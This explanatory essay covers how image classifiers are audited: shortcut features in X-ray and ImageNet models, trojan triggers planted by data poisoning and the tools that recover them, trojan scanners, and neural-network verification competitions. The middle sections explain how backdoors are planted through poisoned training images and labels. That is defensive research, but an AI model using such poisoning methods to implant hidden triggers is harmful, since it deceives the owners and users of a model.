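A counterfactual image is an altered copy that shows what would have to be different for the answer to change. DeGrave and colleagues made such images with CycleGAN, which trains two image-to-image networks together. Network G turns negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and network F does the reverse. Two further networks try to tell the generated images from real ones, which pushes G and F to imitate each collection closely. Another part of the loss compares each image with the result of converting it and converting it back:

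cycle loss = average of ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + average of ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

Here x is a negative X-ray, y is a positive one, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences. This makes G less likely to replace the patient with a different one.

The networks changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19. They also added or removed laterality markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders.

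CycleGAN learned these changes from the two collections of images, without using the classifiers, so the changes show how the collections differ, including in ways a classifier might ignore. When the researchers ran the classifiers on the altered images, the predictions reliably flipped. At least some of the altered features must therefore affect the predictions. Because the lungs and the markers changed together, this test cannot separate their effects.

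A more recent tool, *RoentMod*, adds one chosen medical finding to a real X-ray while preserving the rest. Radiologists judged its images realistic 93% of the time and saw the requested finding 89% to 99% of the time. If adding one disease changes a model's score for a different one, the model may be using the first as a shortcut. This behaviour appeared in models that detect many diseases at once and in foundation models, large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. Training on the edited images removed the shortcut.

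### Swapping the markers

The most direct test is to change only the suspected cue and measure the effect. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images. They measured the model's output in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The last two columns of the table convert their figures into probabilities.

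| Change | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker from the positive image pasted onto the negative one | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Marker from the negative image pasted onto the positive one | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative image | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

Pasting one letter onto the image lowered the model's probability for its original answer from nearly 100% to about 50%. The other two changes had large effects on the log odds, but the probability of the original answer stayed fairly high.

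Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's score, so the researchers repeated each experiment with 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their reported significance levels imply that none of these patches lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did. Four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and four had a larger effect than moving the shoulders.

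The intervention addresses the criticism of saliency maps because it measures how the classifier itself responds. The map is used only to choose what to test. But the table describes individual images, so an owner would have to repeat the swaps on many X-rays to learn how often a marker decides the diagnosis.

DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative images, so that a classifier can't infer the label from the source. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, describes a way to check a dataset before using it. The tester trains a "detective" network to respond to one known shortcut, such as image sharpness, and applies it to the new dataset. If the detective can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the shortcut is present. Detectives for sharpness and contrast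 found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The method checks only for shortcuts for which the tester has trained a detective.

### Noise on the water around a drake

The X-ray researchers had only two classes to inspect, but ImageNet has 1,000, and nobody has a list of likely shortcuts for each. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used the network's own neurons to find possible shortcuts. They chose an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because single neurons in such networks often respond to things a person can recognise.

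For each class, they multiplied each final-layer neuron's average activation by its weight for that class. A neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the logit. They kept the five neurons with the largest contributions in each of 232 classes, 1,160 in all. Five online workers looked at the images that most activated each neuron, with heat maps, and decided whether the neuron responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 neurons in 93 classes responded to something other than the object. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons did.

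The neuron's activations also show where the cue is in each image. Singla and Feizi used them as a mask to add noise to that region in ordinary classifiers' test images:

x′ = x + σ · (z ⊙ m)

Here z is random noise, m is the mask with values from 0 to 1, σ sets the noise's strength, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The researchers preferred noise to black patches because standard networks had not been trained on images with black patches, so the patch itself could have caused a wrong answer.

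A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the unaltered drake images correctly. Light noise on any of the surrounding features, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while the same noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some surrounding feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object.

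These results cover only features that a person can see in a particular place. Singla and Feizi note that their method might miss cues that aren't confined to one region, such as a person's sex. They also examined only five neurons per class, and the fourth and fifth responded to features outside the object more often than the first three did, so there are probably more shortcuts.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

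Damaging the water tests whether a classifier needs it to recognise a drake, but not whether water alone would make it predict "drake". Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for cues that trigger a class on their own in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), and called them harmful spurious features.

Their method looks at combinations of neurons. For class *k*, they multiply each final-layer activation by its weight for that class, which gives a list ψ that adds up to the logit apart from a constant. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists vary most among the class's training images. With ψ̄ for the class average and v for one direction of length 1, that direction contributes

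α = (sum of v's entries) · (v · (ψ − ψ̄))

to the logit. Suppose there are two neurons and ψ − ψ̄ is (3, 1). The direction (0.6, 0.8) contributes 1.4 × 2.6 = 3.64, and the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6), contributes 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. Together they give 4, which is exactly how far the logit is above the class average.

To see what a direction represents, the researchers started from a plain grey image and used APGD to raise α as far as possible within a budget. For each class, they did this for 128 directions and kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to that class. One researcher reviewed all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second checked the suspicious cases. They agreed on 322 harmful features in 233 classes.

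For "hummingbird", one direction produced a bird feeder and no bird. A feeder appears in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15%. Neuhaus and colleagues searched for real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds and found many that four classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Some showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this fault if the test set has no pictures of feeders without hummingbirds. They also examined the top five neurons for "hummingbird" by Singla and Feizi's measure. These neurons mostly responded to similar pictures, and none identified the feeder.

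They then built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 such features, none of which contain the object. The score is an AUC that compares the class probability on these photographs with that on real test images of the class. A model that ignores the feature should score close to 1.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
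| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L, CLIP | Two billion web pictures, then ImageNet | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| EVA-G | Several large collections, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 |

The researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four chosen models had misclassified, so these scores do not measure how often classifiers misclassify photographs of an empty feeder. One of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt, which may make the other ConvNeXt models look worse.

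The owner can also use the direction to repair the model without retraining it. Whenever α is positive, the owner subtracts it from the logit, so the feeder can no longer add to the score for "hummingbird". On the adversarially trained network, this raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. AUC gains on the other models in the table were at most 0.016.

### Larger models still use shortcuts

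In the table, more varied labels seem to help. ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, has about 21,000 classes, including "bird feeder", so a network that trains on it has to tell feeders from birds. Training on two billion web pictures helped ConvNeXt-L less than training on ImageNet-21k did. EVA-G is far larger than ViT-B but scored almost the same.

More recent studies also find that scale has not solved the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models that learn from pictures and text. Model size was the factor most strongly associated with ImageNet performance, but the study concludes that increasing it is not enough to prevent reliance on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 misleading patterns to test 15 large models that answer questions about pictures, and even the best often relied on these patterns. Further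 training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen, with some loss of overall performance. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Large medical models have similar problems. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes tests of 20 models for microscope images of tissue from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. The review warns that a model may represent the hospital without using it to reach a diagnosis. But in controlled tests where the centre predicted the label, the models made more errors as they gained more access to technical cues about the centre.

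A classifier can also learn to recognize signs of treatment instead of the disease. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. A classifier that relies on the drain can miss untreated patients, who need treatment most. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) mentions a similar case, in which models used heart monitor cables to detect atelectasis, another lung condition.

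*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an automated search for the chest-drain shortcut. The researchers broke a medical model's activations into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without. A language model then rated how likely each feature was to be a misleading cue, without seeing any labels for drains. In one version of the prompt, the researchers asked about tubes and similar devices. In another, they asked only for cues that were not evidence of the disease. The second version is closer to an owner's situation because it doesn't require anyone to suspect the drain in advance.

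## The search for triggers planted in ImageNet classifiers

When a search for shortcuts finds nothing, the owner can't tell whether the model has none or the tool missed them. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested such tools by planting known faults in an ImageNet classifier. They trained the model to give chosen wrong answers when certain triggers appeared, then measured which tools helped people identify the triggers. With the best single tool, people picked the right trigger from eight options 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

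Planted faults of this kind are called trojans or backdoors. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so a trojaned model can score well on them.

### Patches, styles and forks

The researchers planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 by data poisoning, which means altering a few training images or their labels. They then trained the network for two more passes over the training set. There were four trojans of each kind:

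- Patches: The researchers pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. They varied the patch's colour and position and blurred its edges, so that the network could not simply learn to respond to sharp edges.
- Styles: They redrew one in every 3,000 images in the texture of another picture, such as jellybeans or elephant skin, and changed the label.
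- Natural objects: They changed only labels. For example, a detection program found photographs that already contained a fork, and the researchers relabelled some of them "cicada".

Half of the patch and style trojans work on any picture, and the other half work only on pictures of one class. For instance, a strawberry patch makes the classifier label a red wolf as a goose, but it should not affect pictures of other animals.

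In tests, the patches produced the chosen wrong answer on 92% to 98% of images, the styles on 82% to 100%, and the natural objects on only 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points, which an owner without the original network might not notice.

### From noise to a picture of the trigger

Feature synthesis tools create an image that makes the model output a chosen class, so the tester does not need any images that contain the trigger. The simplest version works like a gradient attack with no limit on the size of the change. It starts from random pixels and follows the gradient of the logit for a chosen class, such as "bullfrog", until the model assigns that class a high probability.

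Without further constraints, the result often looks like noise, because many meaningless patterns also raise the logit. One remedy is to require a patch that works in many settings. The program pastes the patch into different pictures at random positions, distorts it at random, and adjusts it to minimise

average of L(x with p pasted in, target class) + λ · TV(p)

Here p is the patch, x is a background picture, L is the loss for the target class, and λ sets the weight of the second term. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the penalty favours smooth shapes over speckle. For example, a row with brightness values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 has a total variation of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, while a row with values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has a total variation of 0.2.

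An image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called the latent code into a realistic picture, can constrain the patches more tightly. The program computes gradients back through the classifier and into the generator, then adjusts the generator's internal numbers instead of the pixels. The resulting patches tend to look like objects because the generator was trained to produce pictures of objects. One such tool, RFLA-Perturb, makes one patch at a time, while RFLA-Gen retrains the generator to produce many different patches.

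Casper and colleagues also tested TABOR, an older tool for reconstructing small triggers, and several kinds of feature visualisation, which makes a picture that strongly activates one neuron. The neuron can be the output for the target class or one inside the network. Some versions build the picture from waves (Fourier), and others use a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position (CPPN).

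### What people recognised

For each trojan, the researchers gave each tool the target class and kept its ten best pictures. They then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. The table shows how often people chose the right trigger, averaged over the four trojans of each kind and over all twelve.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve |
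|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE (described below) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| CPPN, target class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, target class | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
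| All tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The three best tools did best on natural objects, even though those trojans worked least often, so how often a trojan works is a poor guide to how easily people can identify it. Every tool failed on styles. People who saw all the pictures together did worse on styles than they would have by guessing, so the pictures probably misled them.

Similar tools can also fail on different triggers. With RFLA-Perturb, 98% of people recognised the fork and 10% recognised the strawberry patch. With RFLA-Gen, 1% recognised the fork and 69% recognised the strawberry patch. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend using several tools at once, although the 49% recognition rate with the tools combined was not significantly better than the rate with the best single tool.

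The researchers also gave the test to CLIP, an image-text model, to see whether it could replace people. Its average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the tool. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models might do better.

### Maps need a picture of the trigger

Saliency maps highlight pixels in a picture that the tester already has, so they can't reveal a fork trigger to someone with no pictures of forks. Casper and colleagues gave these methods an advantage by supplying 100 pictures with the trigger patches. They ran 16 methods on two trojaned networks and measured how well each map matched the patch's position.

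Most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture in turn and measures how the output changes, consistently did better. Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) reported a similar result earlier in *What Do You See?*, where six of the seven explanation methods they tried on 36 trojaned models failed to highlight the whole trigger.

### Cats that turn envelopes into cartons

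A synthetic patch can mislead the tester even if it looks like a familiar object. A patch that resembles a cat may fool the network through some faint pattern that people overlook, in which case a real cat would have no effect. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, searched instead for natural images that cause errors when pasted into other pictures. Their program, SNAFUE, works in four steps:

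1. Choose two classes, such as "envelope" and "carton", and use a generator to make ten patches that cause the network to classify envelopes as cartons.
2. Run these patches and about 250,000 natural images through the network, and record the activations just before the final layer.
3. Keep the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any that the network already associates with cartons.
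4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 pictures of envelopes at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the probability of "carton" most.

The third step saves computation because pasting 300 images into 50 pictures takes 15,000 tests, while pasting every image would take about 12.5 million.

The search found that pictures of cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and pictures of young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. The researchers attribute both errors to biases in the training data. Other errors seemed to come from how the network represents images. For example, red or orange cars led it to output the label "fiddler crab".

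They then ran the search on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network easily confuses. Of the 50,000 natural images it selected, 6.9% caused the intended error at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from real pictures of the target class. The selected images were about two-thirds as likely to work as those patches, even though they were chosen for not looking like the target to the network. A comparison with randomly chosen photographs would show more clearly how much the search contributed, since a pasted patch also hides part of the original picture.

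The search did much worse on unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic objects, because a car's vision system that made this mistake might miss a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 natural images fooled the network at least half the time, though synthetic patches usually did. An owner who finds a working synthetic patch therefore still has to test whether any real object has the same effect.

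### Four secret triggers

The trojaned network also had four natural-object trojans whose triggers the researchers had kept secret. Finding these triggers became part of a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered $1,000 for each secret trigger and $4,000 for the new tool that most improved on the 49% record. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) published the guesses in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*.

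| Trigger and wrong answer | RFLA-Gen2 | TextCAVs | FEUD | Prototype Generation | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon → lawn mower | wooden spoon | spoon | spoon | spoon | spoon |
| Carrot → drum | carrot | carrot | basket | carrot | barrel |
| Chair → coho salmon | chair | chair | chair | chair | white dog |
| Potted plant → punching bag | flowerpot | potted plant | potted plant | Christmas tree | boxing gloves |

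RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of RFLA-Gen by Yun and colleagues, identified all four and also set a new record on the original twelve trojans. FEUD, which came second on those twelve, uses gradients to synthesise a patch, CLIP to describe it in words, and an image generator to redraw it to match the description.

TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, also identified all four secret triggers but produces words instead of pictures. It converts a word's CLIP embedding into a direction v in the classifier's own activations, then computes

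sensitivity = v · ∂S/∂h

where S is a class's logit and h is the list of activations. This estimates how much the logit rises when the activations shift towards the word. TextCAVs then compares the result with that for a clean ImageNet network. Suppose the sensitivity of "drum" to "stick" is 5 in both networks, while its sensitivity to "carrot" is 3 in the trojaned network and 0.5 in the clean one. The differences are 0 and 2.5, so "carrot" ranks first.

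RFLA-Gen2 also used a clean network for comparison. An owner who fine-tuned a public model can compare it with the original, but one who bought a finished model may not have a clean version. The style trojans remained hard to find even with these new tools.

### Scanning models for trojans

Testers using the benchmark know which class each trojan makes the model predict, but the owner of a downloaded model may not know whether it has a trojan at all. A scanner therefore searches for a trigger for each possible wrong answer and assesses the model by how well the best trigger works.

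Searching over pixels often produces adversarial noise, which fools clean models too and so causes false alarms. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, search with a diffusion model instead. The classifier's gradients guide it towards a pattern that raises the target class and lowers the original one, and random noise at each step discourages fragile patterns. The scanner then adds the finished pattern δ to new images x of the original class and computes

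score = average of [ P(target | x + δ) − P(original | x + δ) ]

If the target class gets an average probability of 0.85 and the original class gets 0.05, the score is the difference, 0.8. A high score suggests a trojan. With 1,000 classes there are 999,000 ordered pairs to try, so a faster version tries each target with only the least similar original class, which leaves 1,000 pairs.

DISTIL was 81% to 95% accurate at telling trojaned classifiers from clean ones on BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks. On six sets of classifiers from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, it was 78% to 85% accurate, though an older scanner did better on three of the sets. DISTIL was only 64% accurate on programs that locate objects in pictures, where the next best method reached 54%.

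When trojans are rare, a positive result at these accuracies doesn't prove much. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have trojans and a scanner correctly classifies 90% of the trojaned models and 90% of the clean ones. It will flag 9 trojaned models and 99 clean ones, so about one warning in twelve will be correct.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, TrojAI's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), compares trigger searches with methods that look for statistical oddities in a model's weights. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the tester has reference models, but it is much less effective on large models. Trigger searches need more computation but were arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

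### Planted faults and ordinary ones

A tool that finds planted trojans may still miss faults that arise in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, which may make it easier to find. Mirzaei and colleagues rely on this difference in their scanner, assuming that clean models respond much less to the shortcuts they have learned. The test was also easier than an owner's real task because the target class was known and there were only eight options to choose from.

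In other ways, planted trojans may be harder to find. A developer who looks through the hummingbird training pictures will notice the feeders, but wouldn't think to check whether the network associates forks with cicadas. A class's ordinary features can also hide a trojan. Tagade and Rumbelow, who made Prototype Generation, found that maximizing a class's logit mostly brought out features the network had learned normally.

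The main argument for planted trojans, as for the slices planted to test Domino, is that the tester knows the right answer and can tell when a tool is wrong. Casper and colleagues reasonably call the benchmark a basic sanity check. If a saliency method can't locate a patch that controls the classifier's answer on more than 90% of images, that is good evidence against the method. Success is weaker evidence, because the tool may not work on subtler faults.

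As in the Domino tests, the network may also have faults that nobody planted. SNAFUE's guess of "boxing gloves" for "punching bag" counted as an error, but the network may have learned that association from normal photographs.

When a scanner finds a trigger that works, this is evidence of a weakness but not of tampering. Reese and colleagues report that ordinary training can produce "natural trojans", such as a link between cows and grass, which an attacker could exploit like planted ones. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) also notes that a trigger search may turn up unintended biases. Finding a trigger doesn't guarantee that the model can be repaired, either. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a trojan completely without harming the model's normal performance.

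## The verification competition and proofs of robustness

A search for failures can't show that none exist, however many attacks or triggers the tester tries. Given a classifier, an image and a perturbation budget, a verification program tries either to prove that no change within the budget alters the prediction or to find a counterexample, a change that does. It may run out of time before doing either.

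The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared these programs every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which 11 teams entered 13 programs. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore raises a program's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16.

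### Interval bounds and branching

A verifier proves that an image is safe by checking the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus a wrong class's logit. If the margin with every wrong class stays positive for all allowed changes to the image, the prediction cannot change. Finding the smallest margin exactly is usually too slow, so the verifier computes a lower bound, a value that the margin can't fall below. The image is proven safe if this bound is positive for every wrong class, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

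Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.2, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. The first pixel, x₁, can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the second, x₂, from 0.1 to 0.3. A small network computes

margin = relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₁ − 2·x₂) + 0.05

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Most of the networks in the competition use this function. Interval bound propagation carries the range of possible values through each operation:

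1. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the ReLU leaves this range unchanged.
2. x₁ − 2·x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.4.
3. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.05 = −0.25.

This bound is too low because it combines values that can't occur together. The first ReLU is lowest when x₁ is 0.4, and the second is highest when x₁ is 0.6.

The verifier can do better by splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − 2·x₂. If it is positive or zero, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, and the margin is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − 2·x₂) + 0.05 = x₂ + 0.05, which is at least 0.15. If it is negative, the second ReLU gives 0, and the margin is x₁ − x₂ + 0.05, which is also at least 0.15. The margin is positive in both cases, so no allowed change can alter the prediction. The proof works only because the verifier keeps the formulas, which lets x₁ cancel in the first case.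 If it kept only ranges, its lower bound on the margin in that case would still be −0.25.

In this method, called branch and bound, the program computes a bound for each branch, sets aside the branches with a positive bound, and splits the others on the sign of another ReLU's input. Once every sign in a branch is fixed, the network is linear there and the program can find the exact minimum. Given unlimited time, it always reaches an answer. But each undecided ReLU can double the number of branches, so 30 undecided ReLUs can produce over a billion branches.

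### How α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds

Better bounds leave fewer branches to split. CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each undecided ReLU with straight lines instead of a range. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

relu(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, l is −0.2 and u is 0.4, so relu(z) is at most ⅔ · (z + 0.2). Putting this into the formula for the margin gives

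margin ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − ⅔ · (x₁ − 2·x₂ + 0.2) + 0.05 = (x₁ + x₂)/3 − 0.083

The right-hand side has a minimum of about 0.083, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1. This positive lower bound proves robustness without any split. It is below the true minimum of 0.15 because the line lies above the ReLU everywhere except at its two ends.

When a ReLU is added to the margin instead of subtracted, the program needs a line below it. Any line α·z with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the margin is relu(z) − 0.5·z + 0.05, with z again between −0.2 and 0.4. Choosing α = 0 gives a lower bound of −0.15 on the margin, and α = 1 gives −0.05, but α = 0.5 gives +0.05, which completes the proof. α-CROWN finds good values of α by gradient ascent on the bound.

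β-CROWN makes use of the condition that defines each branch. Suppose the margin in one branch is x₁ − 0.3, x₁ ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, and the branch covers only cases where x₁ − 0.4 is at least zero. Without this condition, the bound is −0.1. The program can subtract β · (x₁ − 0.4), which is never negative in this branch, so the result is still a lower bound. With β = 1, it is 0.1. The program adjusts β by gradient ascent too.

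The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods with branch and bound and runs them on a graphics processor. It also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of values. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, reports that α,β-CROWN won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

### Results on image classifiers in 2026

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,813.6 and 1,725.5 points.

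Image classifiers were harder than the overall figure suggests, because almost a third of the tasks involved tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the tasks across the seven sets of image classifiers in the table. Some of the time limits in the table are averages.

| Networks and images | Weights | Tasks | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
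| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Networks trained for provability, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | not stated | 60 | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Fully connected networks, three datasets | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
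| Binary networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The program solved every task on VGG-16, the largest network, but in some of those tasks only one pixel could change, so few ReLUs could have been undecided. It failed on 77 tasks with vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16. These transformers multiply activations together and use functions that are harder than ReLUs to bound with straight lines.

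The share of tasks proved does not measure a model's robustness, because the benchmarks' designers chose the tasks. For the CIFAR-100 networks, they left out images that plain CROWN could already prove safe. For the vision transformers, they also left out images on which PGD had found an error. The team behind α,β-CROWN designed both of these benchmarks and the one for TinyImageNet, so the choice of tasks may suit that program.

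SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, helps distinguish what attacks contribute from what proof methods contribute. It runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN on the CIFAR-100 networks (33) and on the networks trained for provability (11), but proved no tasks in either set. An owner who only wanted to find errors in these networks would have gained nothing from the more complex program.

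### Wrong answers and unconfirmed proofs

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Verifiers can contain bugs, and the organisers usually don't know the right answers. If one verifier reports a proof and another returns a counterexample, the organisers run the counterexample through the network to check it. A verifier therefore loses points for a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample.

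Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate had 955 such answers, which its developer blames mainly on a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

α,β-CROWN's error came on SoundnessBench, a set of tasks in which the designers hid counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. NeuralSAT made eight errors on the same 60 tasks.

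On the vision transformer benchmark, a verifier can get credit for a doubtful proof. ACT reported proving all 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT received full marks because no program found a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had already removed the images with known errors, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. No program has contradicted its 77 additional results, but none has confirmed them either. Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal requiring verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

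### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change within the budget alters the answer. It is a lower limit on accuracy under the worst allowed change, and robust accuracy under attack is an upper limit. For a given network, the gap between the two is the share of images on which the attack found no error and the verifier found no proof.

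The competition networks that were trained for provability have such figures for 10,000 test images each. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives the highest accuracy the network could have under the worst allowed change.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
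| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

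At 8/255, the CNN-7's accuracy under the worst allowed change is between 35.49% and 36.83%, so no future attack within that limit can push it below 35.49%. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but could still be the more robust of the two, because the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided.

The best RobustBench model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same 8/255 budget, about 40 points above the CNN-7's certified accuracy. The RobustBench score is not proven, so a better attack could close part of this gap. But years of attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lowered its score by only about three points, and the CNN-7 classifies only 57.19% of clean images correctly, which is below the RobustBench model's accuracy under attack. Most of the gap is therefore probably accuracy that developers give up to make a network's robustness provable.

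This loss comes from certified training. Adversarial training uses PGD to estimate the worst-case loss, and the estimate can be too low. Certified training instead computes a loss from the verifier's lower bound on the margin, which can only be too high:

loss found by PGD ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the bound

In the two-pixel example with only two classes, the true worst margin of 0.15 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.62, and the interval bound of −0.25 gives a loss of 0.83. Training on the interval loss pushes the network towards weights for which even crude intervals can prove robustness, and this restricts what it can learn. The networks in the table used MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted average of the PGD loss and the interval loss.

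The weighting controls how much clean accuracy a developer gives up. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, criticise the usual practice of publishing one setting per method, since a method can look better just because its developers chose a different balance. They searched automatically for each method's best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. Many published settings were poorly tuned, and recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger budgets. No method was best throughout. MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees, while another method, SABR, generally did better where clean accuracy was high.

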